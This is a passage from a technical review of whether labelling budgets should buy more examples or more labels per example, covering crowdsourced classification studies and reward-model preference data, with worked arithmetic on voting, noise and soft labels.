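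Ipeirotis and colleagues later extended the study. They ran each experiment 50 times instead of 10, on eight datasets, and replaced accuracy with the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is fairer when one category is rare. One of their results contradicts the signal measure. With q = 0.6 and free examples, they did better with ten labels on each mushroom than with one label on each of ten times as many mushrooms. According to the signal measure, ten single labels should have been worth 1.8 times as much as the vote among ten labels on one mushroom. The mushrooms ran out after about 5,700 single labels, so there is no comparison at larger budgets, but the result suggests that the tree made poor use of noisy single labels.

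### Why flexible models suffer more from noise

A few wrong labels tend to affect a simple model less than a flexible one. *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2014) illustrates this with a model that learns from labelled examples who counts as a senior citizen. If the model can only set a single cut-off age, a few wrong labels hardly move it, because the cut-off has to fit all the examples. A label on a new person near the boundary is then more useful than a second label on a 20-year-old. A more flexible model can divide the ages into any number of bands, so if an annotator mislabels one 40-year-old, it can create a band just for that age and then misclassify other 40-year-olds.

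The most extreme case is a model that copies the label of the most similar training example. Suppose q = 0.7 and similar examples always belong to the same class. The model is then wrong 30% of the time, and adding more examples with one label each won't change that. Using the majority of three labels for each example cuts the error to 21.6%. If the model instead copied the majority label of the 15 most similar examples, it would already average out most of the noise, and repeated labels would help much less.

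Lin and colleagues compared single labels with relabelling on artificial data with 50 features, a budget of 500 labels and annotators who were right 75% of the time. Their relabelling schemes stopped once further labels could not change the majority answer. The best-of-three scheme requested a third label only if the first two differed, so it gave the same result as three labels while using about 2.4 labels on average. Logistic regression and support vector machines did best with single labels. Decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which can fit more irregular patterns, did better with relabelling. The benefit of relabelling also grew as the researchers allowed the decision tree more levels.

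They then simulated annotators on 12 real datasets and trained a logistic regression on each, with half as many labels as the dataset had examples. When annotators were right 55% of the time, relabelling helped on five of the datasets, the only ones with at least 100 features. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a type of model can classify correctly however they are labelled. For a linear classifier, it equals the number of features plus one, so a linear model with thousands of features can fit a lot of noise. Three of the five datasets had more features than labels.

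Relabelling performed better when annotators were right 75% of the time, although single labels still did better on some datasets. When Lin and colleagues replaced logistic regression with a flexible classifier such as a decision tree, relabelling tended to do better in all cases, but the results were less accurate. Choosing a model that copes better with noise can therefore help more than a second label.

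Lin and colleagues also name annotator accuracy and budget as factors, besides the flexibility of the classifier. In their artificial data, relabelling helped most with annotators of intermediate accuracy rather than with the worst ones. The schemes with up to five or seven labels helped most when annotators were right 65% of the time, and the best-of-three scheme helped most somewhere between 65% and 75%. The voting arithmetic also gives the largest gain at intermediate accuracy.

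Relabelling did better at small budgets, but single labels overtook it at about 4,000 labels when annotators were right 55% of the time, and at about 60,000 when they were right 75% of the time. This seems to conflict with Sheng and colleagues, who found that repeated labels helped once the learning curve had flattened. The design of the trees may explain the difference. Lin and colleagues limited theirs to ten levels, which allows at most 1,024 leaves (end points). With 500 labels there is less than one label per possible leaf, but with 60,000 there are about 59, and the majority within a leaf works like a vote. A tree without such a limit can keep adding leaves as the data grows, so it may go on fitting individual errors. Lin and colleagues could also generate unlimited new examples, while Sheng and colleagues had a few thousand at most.

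### Finding careless annotators from single labels

Repeated labels can also show which annotators are unreliable. With one label per example, the standard statistical method for estimating annotator quality fails, because it has no second opinion to compare with and concludes that everyone is perfect. Khetan and colleagues got around this by using the classifier as the second opinion. Their algorithm works as follows:

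1. Train a classifier on the labels as they are.
2. Use it to predict the class of every training example.
3. Compare each worker's labels with these predictions, and estimate how often that worker gives each label to each class.
4. For every example, combine the label with the worker's estimated record to calculate how likely each class is to be the right one.
5. Train the classifier again with these probabilities as weights.

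Steps 2 to 5 can be repeated, though two rounds of training were enough in the experiments. Suppose that on a two-class task, one worker agrees with the classifier's predictions 90% of the time and another agrees 50% of the time. In the next round of training, the first worker's label counts as 90% evidence for the class they chose, while the other worker's label counts as 50% for each class and has no effect. The method works only if the classifier fits correct labels better than wrong ones. If it memorised every label, it would agree with every worker, and the agreement rates couldn't be used to tell accurate workers from inaccurate ones.

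The error bound mentioned in the previous section limits how much worse the trained model can be than the best model of its type. When the total number of labels is fixed and all workers are equally accurate, the main part of the bound is proportional to

√K / (1 − 2β)

where β is the average probability that the labels on an example leave on the wrong class. With one label, β = 2q(1 − q), because a correct label leaves a probability of 1 − q on the wrong class and an incorrect one leaves q. More labels per example reduce β, but they also mean fewer examples, which is why √K appears on top. The formula gives these values, where lower is better:

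| Accuracy of one worker (q) | One label per example | Three labels per example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6.25 | 4.67 |
| 0.90 | 1.56 | 1.93 |

The guarantee is better with three labels at q = 0.7 and with one label at q = 0.9. Khetan and colleagues show that one label is best when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

This threshold is weak evidence that less accurate workers need repeated labels, because it may only reflect a loose bound. With single labels, 1 − 2β equals (2q − 1)², so the guarantee gets worse with noise much faster than the signal measure implies. The theorem also covers only two equally common classes. For 100 workers and 95% confidence, it requires about 48,000 labels from each worker, while the 100 simulated workers in one of the experiments gave 500 each.

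That experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A fifth of the workers were always right and the rest guessed, so only 28% of labels were correct on average. With the total number of labels fixed, the new algorithm still did best with one label per image. The standard method, which can only estimate workers' accuracy by comparing their labels with other workers' labels, improved as the number of labels per image rose from one to five. The best allocation for the same budget therefore depended on the training method.

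The team repeated the comparison on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with 1.2 million labels from 1,000 simulated workers. One label on each of 1.2 million images gave a lower error than nine labels on each of about 133,000.

For MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes, they used the original labels from workers who had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared in each picture. With a budget of 35,000 annotations, the algorithm again did best with one per image. This is the most realistic test of the method because real workers made the mistakes.

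When Khetan and colleagues used all nine or so annotations per image, the choice of method made only a small difference to the F1 score, which combines the share of objects a model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. Majority voting reached 0.433, the standard method 0.447 and the new method 0.451. Training on the final, checked annotations gave 0.512, so the new method closed less than a quarter of the gap between majority voting and clean labels.

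The simulated workers were also unusually easy to tell apart, since each was either always right or guessing. When all annotators make mistakes at about the same rate, knowing who gave a label helps little.

### Two experiments on the same digits

The clearest case for repeated labels in neural networks comes from Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*. In their first experiment, a network saw two poker hands and the three shared cards already on the table, and had to pick the hand more likely to win. To label each example, the researchers dealt the last two cards at random and noted the winner. They got repeated labels by dealing again for the same hands. In one example, the stronger hand wins 67% of the time, so a single deal gives the wrong label a third of the time.

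This task resembles preference data more than classifying mushrooms does, because the network compares two options and some pairs are much more evenly matched than others. Networks trained on few deals per pair improved faster at first but generally reached a lower peak. Using too many deals per pair made training very inefficient.

Bertram and colleagues then used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and added noise at four levels. They tried between 1 and 99 labels per image, combined by majority vote, and ranked these designs by the highest accuracy reached and then by how quickly they reached it.

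| Share of wrong labels | Best number of labels per image | Highest accuracy target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 40% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 60% | 11 | 99.3% |
| 80% | 15 | 99.0% |

With 20% noise, networks trained on one or three labels per image both reached 98% accuracy after about a million labels. But the network trained on one label per image needed 28 million labels to reach 99%, compared with 5.5 million for the one trained on three, and never reached 99.2%. With 80% noise, networks trained on one or three labels per image learned nothing. Raising the number of labels per image during training worked better than keeping it fixed. At 20% noise, a network that went from one label per image to three and then five reached 99.3% after 27 million labels, while one that used five throughout needed 63 million.

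These results are less relevant to a labelling budget than they first appear. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the researchers drew fresh labels each time the network returned to an image. By 60 million labels, every design had used about 1,000 labels per image and there were no new images left to label, so the experiment mainly compares training on a vote with training on the individual labels in turn. The researchers also multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by the number of labels per image. Chance probably affected the rankings too, since with 11 labels per image the network reached 99.3% sooner at 60% noise than at 40%. In the poker experiment, the network kept receiving new hands instead of reused ones, so the lower peaks for single labels there are better evidence for repetition.

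Shimizu and Wakabayashi (2022), in *Effect of Label Redundancy in Crowdsourcing for Training Machine Learning Models*, tested the same digits with a fixed budget and reached the opposite conclusion. Their largest budget was 60,000 labels, enough for one on every image or five on each of 12,000 images. They simulated workers who were right 30%, 60% or 90% of the time. Single labels gave the best results at every accuracy and every budget, although the differences were very small when workers were right 30% of the time and the budget was large.

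The same held for two harder image datasets. Single labels also did better in all but one condition on two tasks that required finding names in text, such as those of people or drugs. Shimizu and Wakabayashi suggest that training works like a majority vote over similar examples, which would make a separate vote on each example unnecessary. However, when they repeated labels, they collected at least five per example, so they can't rule out that two or three would have helped.

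The result was different for film reviews. The researchers trained BERT, a language model pretrained on a large amount of text, to tell positive reviews from negative ones. In most conditions, the number of labels per review hardly affected performance. BERT needed relatively few examples to learn the task, so the harm from having fewer examples was smaller and roughly balanced the gain from cleaner labels.

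### Several right answers to the same query

A recent search experiment compares breadth with a different kind of depth, the number of passages marked relevant to each query. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models to match a query with passages that help answer it. Large training sets usually mark only one relevant passage per query, so the researchers used a language model to look for more. It found an average of 5.5 per query in one dataset and 6.5 in another.

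The researchers used the number of positive labels to approximate annotation cost, and compared labelling more queries with finding more relevant passages for each query. When labels were expensive, labelling more queries helped more. When a language model supplied labels cheaply, both approaches improved the results. The number of positive labels probably understates the cost of finding more passages per query, because someone also has to read the passages that turn out to be irrelevant.

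Adding passages without adding queries improved results only modestly. On the smaller dataset, the share of queries with an answer among the top 20 results rose from 76.2% to 77.0% with the best of four training methods and fell slightly with the other three.

A second positive passage gives the model new text to learn from, whereas a second label is another judgment of the same text. In preference data, the closest equivalent to a second passage is another pair of responses to the same prompt. The search results therefore support using more prompts, but they don't show how many annotators should judge each pair.

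### What to expect for preference data

Preference labels are noisy by the standards of these experiments. Annotators for OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If they were all equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 84% of the time. Anthropic's workers agreed with its researchers 63% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 63% if the researchers were always right and about 76% if they made as many mistakes as the workers. These are averages over easy and hard comparisons. When two responses are almost equally good, a single label is close to random. Many preference labels are therefore as noisy as those for which flexible classifiers benefited from repeated labeling.

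A reward model can also memorise errors, since it has far more parameters than there are labels. But it starts from a trained language model, which should help it pool labels from similar comparisons, as BERT seems to have done with film reviews. The classification results suggest that single labels should do about as well as votes, or better, when a reward model trains on many varied comparisons and uses each only once or twice. Repeated labels should be more useful when the dataset is small, when training passes over it many times, or when new prompts are expensive.

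The prediction is least certain for close comparisons. In the mushroom data, voting moves noisy labels towards a known correct answer, but there may be no correct answer about which of two good responses is better. Ipeirotis and colleagues deliberately left cases without a correct answer out of their study, such as a racy celebrity gossip site that could reasonably belong in either of two age categories.

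Khetan and colleagues' method would have a related problem. If most annotators prefer long answers, the reward model will learn to predict that preference, and the labels of an annotator who consistently prefers short answers will often differ from its predictions. The algorithm would then give that person's labels less weight, as it does for someone who guesses.

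## What happens to a reward model when it gets more comparisons, or cleaner ones?

We could test these predictions on preference data by training two reward models with the same labelling budget, one on 12,000 comparisons with one human label each and the other on 4,000 with three labels each, and comparing how well they predict the same held-out judgements. Nobody appears to have published this experiment, either for reward models or for DPO, so we have to infer the answer from studies that varied either the number of comparisons or the quality of their labels.

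### The missing test and how to run it

The nearest thing to it uses MultiPref, Ai2's dataset with four human labels per comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on one of the four labels, picked at random. They trained a second model with a loss that also rewards larger score gaps on comparisons where the four annotators agreed more. The second model scored 3.0 percentage points higher on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, and matched the first with about 30% fewer comparisons. But it used four labels on each. If preparing a comparison costs as much as c labels, the two models cost the same when

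0.7 × (c + 4) = c + 1

which gives c = 6. On these figures, four labels per comparison are worth buying only if preparation costs more than six labels. Part of the gain may also come from the new loss. A version that received random agreement rankings still beat the ordinary model on MultiPref's own test set, though not on RewardBench 2.

Other studies don't test whether a budget is better spent on more comparisons or on more labels for each one. *iREPO* (2024) had groups of 5, 9, 15 or 21 language models judge the same set of responses, and the size of the group made hardly any difference to the trained model. It kept the number of comparisons fixed and didn't test a single judge. *Diverging Preferences* compared training on majority votes with training on every label separately, but used the same comparisons for both. Raghavendra and colleagues made more than 1,000 training runs to study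 how to divide a budget between written demonstrations and comparisons, but never varied the number of labels per comparison.

MultiPref could supply the missing test without any new annotation. Suppose a researcher sets aside 2,000 of its roughly 10,000 comparisons for testing, with no prompt on both sides of the split, and trains on the rest. A budget of 8,000 labels then allows these designs:

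| Labels per comparison | Comparisons if preparation is free | Comparisons if preparation costs one label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 2,667 |
| 3 | 2,667 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1,600 |

For each design, the researcher would draw the labels at random from the four available. The dense designs need two versions, one with majority votes and one with separate labels. Training should stop for each model when it performs best on a small validation set, because training on three separate labels repeats the same text three times per pass.

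The differences between designs will probably be small. With 2,000 test comparisons and an accuracy near 70%, the standard error of one measurement is about a percentage point, so the researcher would have to evaluate every design on the same test comparisons and repeat the experiment over many random splits (Kaufmann and colleagues used 30).

OpenAI's summarisation data could provide a second, smaller test, because some of its comparisons have many labels. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example where 22 annotators split 11 to 11. *HelpSteer3-Preference* is larger than MultiPref but less suitable, because NVIDIA kept the three labels that agreed best. A single label drawn from those three would be cleaner than one bought in the ordinary way, so the test would unfairly favour the sparse design.

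### What more comparisons buy

The oldest figure comes from OpenAI's summarisation project. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports that each doubling of the project's human-labelled training set, up to the full 65,000 comparisons, raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points. On a fixed budget, buying three labels per comparison instead of one cuts the number of comparisons to a third, or 1.58 halvings. At that rate, accuracy falls by about 1.7 points, so the cleaner labels have to raise it by at least that much to compensate.

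The gain from adding comparisons differs between datasets. Shen and colleagues trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on growing portions of four public datasets. People supplied most of the labels in three of them (Anthropic's data, Arena votes and PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset), and a language model labelled the fourth, UltraFeedback. PKU-SafeRLHF gave the largest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the data. If we read these as percentage points, cutting that dataset to a third would lower performance by 3.8 to 7.4 points. Models with 7 billion parameters gained less from each doubling than smaller ones.

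These gains apply to new comparisons from the same source. On RewardBench, which covers other kinds of prompt, more data often brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. PKU-SafeRLHF was the best source for the safety tasks at every size, and 10,000 of its comparisons did better than 140,000 of Anthropic's. A team that needs a reward model for a particular purpose may therefore gain more from finding relevant prompts than from a larger N or K.

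The newest scaling study looks past accuracy to the quality of the responses that a reward model selects. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human annotators. It labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the results. Each small model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the large model scored the choice. The improvement over an average response was close to

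a + b × √(log N)

where N is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. This curve flattens early. Going from 100,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds only about 15% of the total improvement between 600 and 300,000. For the smallest model, a plain logarithm fits almost as well, while growth in proportion to N or √N fits badly.

The square root of a logarithm comes from a selection problem. If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of n random responses lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Each comparison involves two responses, so N comparisons can identify the best of at most 2N.

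To prove that a learner can get near this limit, Aouad and colleagues compare each of about √(2N) responses with every other once. For example, 100 responses form 4,950 pairs. Each pair gets only one label, but each response appears in 99 comparisons, so mistakes average out in its share of wins. Reusing responses can therefore partly replace repeated labels, while each label still covers a new pair.

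The experiments didn't use this design, since each response appeared in only one pair. They also used 300 comparisons for every prompt, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve mostly measures the value of adding prompts. It doesn't show what would happen if a team spread 300,000 comparisons over 300,000 prompts, which is roughly the ratio in the sparse human datasets.

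With human judgements, the kind of test matters as much as the number of comparisons. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The answer with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) counted as the winner, so each label pooled the opinions of all the users who had voted.

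On test pairs in which one response contained a planted error or missed the point, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with checkable answers, larger models improved on more of the tests than smaller ones. There was no trend on subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to style. As the data grew, length and formatting had less effect on their models' scores, while the preferred answers in some of the subjective test sets tend to be longer or richer.

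That result is a reason not to treat the scaling curves as a general case for more comparisons, because many paid preference labels concern subjective quality, where 15 million free labels brought no clear gain. Wang and colleagues did find the free labels useful as a first stage of training. Fine-tuning on human preference datasets then gave better results on many tests, with the clearest gains when the human dataset was small.

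### What wrong labels cost

To measure the effect of noise, Shen and colleagues swapped the winner and the loser in a random 30% of the training comparisons. The table shows the share of the original evaluation accuracy that each reward model kept.

| Base model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Arena | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
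| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Half of the models kept at least 93%. Accuracy hardly moved until the researchers had flipped 30 to 40% of the labels.

A little arithmetic explains why. Suppose a share p of annotators prefer a response. After random flips of a share f of the labels, that response wins a share

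(1 − f) × p + f × (1 − p)

With f = 0.3, a preference of 90% shrinks to 66% and one of 60% shrinks to 54%. Both stay above 50%, so a reward model with enough data still ranks the responses correctly, but with less confidence. Shen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their models, whose predicted probabilities clustered around 50% as the noise increased. On UltraFeedback, the gap between predicted and actual win rates narrowed from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

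Accuracy depends only on which of two responses the reward model scores higher. When a language model trains against the reward, the size of the gap between scores also matters, so noise may do more damage there. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), Gao, Alon and Metzler found that 10 percentage points more noise could lower the tuned model's win rate by 30 points. A later result is less alarming. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their scaling experiment with noisy labels, 33.6% of which differed from the clean ones, the reward gain still grew roughly with √(log N). However, that fit describes only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise lowered the reward at each dataset size.

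The damage from wrong labels also depends on the training objective. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, compared Bradley-Terry training with a classifier that predicts from a single response whether it won. They used existing reward models as annotators and varied the error rate from 5% to 38% over 40,000 comparisons. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifier's performance fell less as errors became more common. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) also reports substantial differences in robustness to label noise among DPO and its variants. Changing the objective requires no new labels, so a team with noisy labels could try it before paying for a second round.

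We can use the flipping results to estimate roughly how much a majority vote of three labels would help. We assume a reward model that reaches 70% accuracy on the original labels and loses 7% of that, or 4.9 percentage points, when 30% of the labels are flipped. The vote would reduce the flip rate from 30% to 21.6%. If accuracy fell in proportion to the flips, the vote would recover 1.4 points. Since most of the loss seems to come at high flip rates, the vote should recover more than that, up to a maximum of 4.9 points. Having fewer comparisons would lower accuracy by 1.7 points at the rate for OpenAI's summaries and by 3.8 to 7.4 points at the rate for PKU-SafeRLHF. So with free comparisons and very noisy labels, the vote might improve accuracy overall on data like the summaries but would probably reduce it on data like PKU-SafeRLHF.

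The case for voting looks weaker for ordinary labels. Flipping experiments add noise to the mistakes annotators have already made, and no one can remove those mistakes at random in the same way. The first few flips change accuracy the least, so correcting natural mistakes may bring little improvement, provided those mistakes are as random as the flips.

Many human mistakes are systematic. Suppose that hurried annotators pick the longer answer on 30% of comparisons without reading either. Random errors would favour long and short answers equally, but these labels all favour the longer one, so the reward model will learn to reward length. More comparisons reinforce this bias, and a vote among three hurried annotators doesn't correct it, because all three pick the longer answer. Simulations with independent errors leave this out and so tend to overstate how well either approach works. They also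 leave out disagreement about what makes a good answer, because their labels come from a single reward model with one set of preferences.

### What Skywork's curation achieved

Randomly flipping labels is a narrow test of data quality. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports a much broader attempt to improve quality, in which people, language models and reward models checked 40 million comparisons collected from more than 40 public sources.

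The first stage ran for eight rounds and covered about a million comparisons. Each round worked roughly as follows:

1. Language models described each comparison, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain, and wrote a guideline for judging it.
2. People checked a small share of the comparisons under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final judgement themselves.
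3. The team trained a reward model on comparisons that language models had labelled and tested it on the ones people had checked.
4. For each human-checked comparison, the team retrieved similar unverified ones. It took eight if the reward model had picked the wrong response, and fewer the more confident the model was in the right one. At 90% confidence it took one.
5. Several language models labelled the retrieved comparisons, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. Each model answered repeatedly, and the team combined the answers within each model and then across models.

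The second stage processed the remaining millions of comparisons without human help. A comparison kept its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it; otherwise, language models judged the comparison. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check. After both stages, 26 million comparisons remained.

The team examined the effect on an early version of the dataset, which had 16 million comparisons. A model trained on an additional 12 million uncurated comparisons did no better than the one trained on only the small starting set, whereas adding curated comparisons brought steady improvement. In one training run, an 8-billion-parameter model needed only about 290,000 curated comparisons (1.8% of the 16 million) to exceed the average score on six benchmarks of the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

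The 290,000 comparisons were the part of the curated data that the model had seen by that point in its run. Producing them took the whole curation process, so their number doesn't measure the cost of the result. Fewer than 20 annotators verified fewer than 500,000 comparisons over the entire project.

We can also learn little about single human labels from the 12 million failed comparisons. The team had put all the comparisons with original human labels into the first stage, so the second stage held only the rest, and most public preference data is labeled by language models. The failure is evidence against adding unchecked machine labels in bulk, but a dataset with one careful human label per comparison might behave quite differently.

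For the same reason, the success of the curated data doesn't show that three human labels beat one. Curation changed which comparisons stayed in the training set, which response won and who chose the winner. The researchers never held the comparisons or the total cost fixed while changing the number of human labels. Their filters also tend to keep comparisons that agree with an existing reward model, so they can remove unusual but valid preferences along with mistakes.

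One result comes close to showing the value of a second opinion. The team took comparisons that the process had rejected, swapped the winner and loser, and put them back into the training data. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised the average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Evidently many of the rejected comparisons were useful but mislabeled. However, the second opinion came largely from models and cost far less than a human label would have.

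In a smaller experiment, the same annotators curated three similar batches of comparisons with different amounts of help, and the team added each batch to the starting data.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting set only | 71.0 |
| Plus comparisons judged from the conversation and responses alone | 71.4 |
| Plus comparisons judged with the description and guideline | 72.1 |
| Plus comparisons judged under the full protocol, with search and other tools | 74.2 |

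Before curation, models trained on the three batches had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided judgement could be chance. The 3.2-point gain from the full protocol is much less likely to be. An annotator who looks up a claim can correct a mistake that three annotators without a search engine would all make. But looking things up takes time, and the team doesn't report how many ordinary labels annotators could have produced in the same hours. Still, if most errors come from missing information, spending on better tools is more promising than paying a second annotator who lacks the same information.

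### More distinct responses instead of more annotators

A label can also become more reliable because the comparison is easier. Sun and colleagues describe the chance that an annotator picks the better response as

P(correct) = σ(β × gap)

where the gap is the difference in quality between the two responses and β is the annotator's ability. An annotator with β = 0 guesses, and one with a very large β is always right. Because the formula multiplies the two, doubling the gap helps exactly as much as doubling the annotator's ability.

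Suppose two responses come from the same model and their quality follows a bell curve with variance σ² (here σ is the standard deviation, not the function above). Average accuracy then depends only on β²σ². The second column below gives the values Sun and colleagues calculate. The third applies the same formula to a majority vote of three independent annotators.

| β²σ² | One label | Vote of three |
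|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% | 74% |
| 2 | 72.5% | 79% |
| 4 | 77.8% | 84% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 89% |

(The published percentages match the formula if σ² is the variance of the gap between two responses. If it is the variance of each response's quality, as the text of the paper has it, the first row should read 72.5%.)

A single label in one row is about as accurate as a vote of three labels in the row above. The gaps in the second row are about 1.4 times as large as those in the first. A team that can find pairs like that gets nearly the accuracy of three annotators while paying for only one.

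Comparing answers to different prompts can enlarge the gaps. Some prompts get better answers than others on average, and this variation adds to the variation among answers to the same prompt. If the two sources of variation have equal variance, the variance of the gap doubles, which again moves the labels down a row.

Sun and colleagues tested this idea on prompts from Anthropic's data, using responses from six language models and 40,000 simulated annotations. The simulated annotator compared either two responses to the same prompt, which is the standard design, or two prompt-and-response pairs drawn at random from the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues then measured how much response quality improved when each reward model picked from 500 responses, and the cross-prompt comparisons generally gave better results.

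To find out why, they sampled ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets, one pairing the two middle-ranked responses and the other pairing the best with the worst. Cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal with the middle pairs, where same-prompt comparisons often failed to produce a useful reward model, but most of that advantage disappeared with the extreme pairs. The average gap between randomly sampled responses was close to the gap in the middle pairs, so a team that samples two responses from one model may be paying annotators to judge near-ties.

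People probably could not do the cross-prompt task as well. A reward model scores every response, whatever the question, but a person would have to decide whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre explanation of a tax rule. The simulated scores may not be meaningful across prompts either. If the annotating model learned from same-prompt comparisons, as reward models usually do, its training did not fix the score level of one prompt relative to another.

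Choosing responses to the same prompt that are more distinct from each other avoids this problem. This requires a few extra responses and a rough reward model, or some other way to guess which responses differ in quality. At the price Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's answers, eight more would cost less than two cents, a fraction of the price of a human label.

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. For data in which the winner is the best of several candidates, it recommends using more candidates when human labels are scarce, and fewer candidates but more comparisons when a model can label cheaply. The advice is less attractive if people have to find the best candidate themselves. The paper puts the work at log₂ of the number of candidates, which is three for a group of eight, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout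 tournament, which takes seven comparisons in total.

The evidence from real labels is mixed. Shen and colleagues selected comparisons whose responses had dissimilar text, then trained models on either these or an equal number of random comparisons. The selection often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones. However, dissimilar text only loosely indicates a gap in quality, since two equally good answers can use different words. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that pairs with small predicted score gaps were the better choice. But its labels came from a simulated judge, and it treated every pair as equally hard to label, which removes much of the reason to avoid close pairs.

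The linear Bradley-Terry model suggests that both results can be right. Suppose two responses differ in one feature by d, scaled so that d equals the score gap. One label then provides p(1 − p) × d² of information about that feature's weight, where p = σ(d).

| Score gap (d) | Annotators who prefer the better response | Information from one label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 |
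| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 |

A label provides the most information when about 92% of annotators would choose the same response. Below that level, comparing responses that differ more makes each label more useful, and such responses often cost less than a second annotator's label. Above it, almost everyone chooses the same response, so the label adds little to what the reward model could already predict.

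## If a comparison has several labels, how should training use them?

Suppose three of five annotators prefer response A and the other two prefer response B. The team can record the majority vote, a win for A. It can discard the comparison as too uncertain. It can train on a soft label of 0.6, the share of annotators who preferred A. Or it can add five separate examples to the training set, three won by A and two by B.

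Under the Bradley-Terry loss, all that matters is the gap between the two scores, d = r(A) − r(B). (For DPO, d is the quantity inside σ in its loss.) Training moves the gap according to the slope of the loss, also called the gradient. A win for A contributes −log σ(d), which has slope σ(d) − 1, and a win for B contributes −log σ(−d), which has slope σ(d). The last two treatments therefore give

soft label: 0.6 × (σ(d) − 1) + 0.4 × σ(d) = σ(d) − 0.6

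five separate examples: 3 × (σ(d) − 1) + 2 × σ(d) = 5 × (σ(d) − 0.6)

These gradients differ only by a factor of five. Both vanish when the model gives A a 60% chance, at a gap of 0.41.

| Treatment | Push when the scores are equal | Push when A is 2 points ahead | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.50 towards A | 0.12 towards A | Never |
| Discard | None | None | – |
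| Soft label | 0.10 towards A | 0.28 towards B | 0.41 |
| Five separate examples | 0.50 towards A | 1.40 towards B | 0.41 |

If every comparison has five labels, a different learning rate can absorb the factor of five, and the soft label is cheaper because the model processes the text once instead of five times. In a dataset that mixes single and repeated labels, separate examples give a comparison with five labels five times the weight of a comparison with one. That is the right weight if the labels are independent, and multiplying the soft-label loss by the number of labels has the same effect. (The equality holds for the total gradient. If the five copies fall into different batches, the model changes a little between them.)

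A vote and a discarding rule both change what the model learns. Take many comparisons on which 60% of people prefer A, with five labels on each:

| Rule | Comparisons kept | Wins for A in the training data | Score gap learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft or separate labels | 100% | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority vote | 100% | 68% | 0.77 |
| Discard 3–2 splits, then vote | 42% | 79% | 1.35 |
| Keep only unanimous comparisons | 9% | 88% | 2.03 |

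Keeping only unanimous comparisons multiplies the gap by exactly the number of labels. Whether the larger gap is an error depends on why the annotators split. If A is better and two of the five annotators misread it, a vote brings the training data closer to the truth. But if 40% of readers prefer B, the vote makes a mild majority preference look strong in the training data.

Discarding labels is common even with one annotator per comparison. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta's Llama 3 team asked annotators to mark each preference at one of four strengths, then trained only on the two strongest and dropped the other labels it had paid for.

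### What a vote loses and what it protects against

*How many labelers do you have?* gives the most detailed theory of this choice. It compares two logistic regressions fitted to the same N examples with K labels each, one using every label and the other using majority votes. In this theory, all annotators share the same feature weights, and a link function, such as the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, turns the weighted score into a probability of choosing each answer. The direction of the estimated weights determines which answer the fitted model favours, and their overall size determines how confident it is.

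For features that follow a bell curve and a large K, the results are:

| | Every label | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the direction, link function right | Proportional to 1/(N × K) | Proportional to 1/(N × √K) |
| Variance of the direction, link function wrong | Proportional to 1/N | Proportional to 1/(N × √K) |
| Size of the weights, link function right | Correct | Too large, by a factor that grows with √K |

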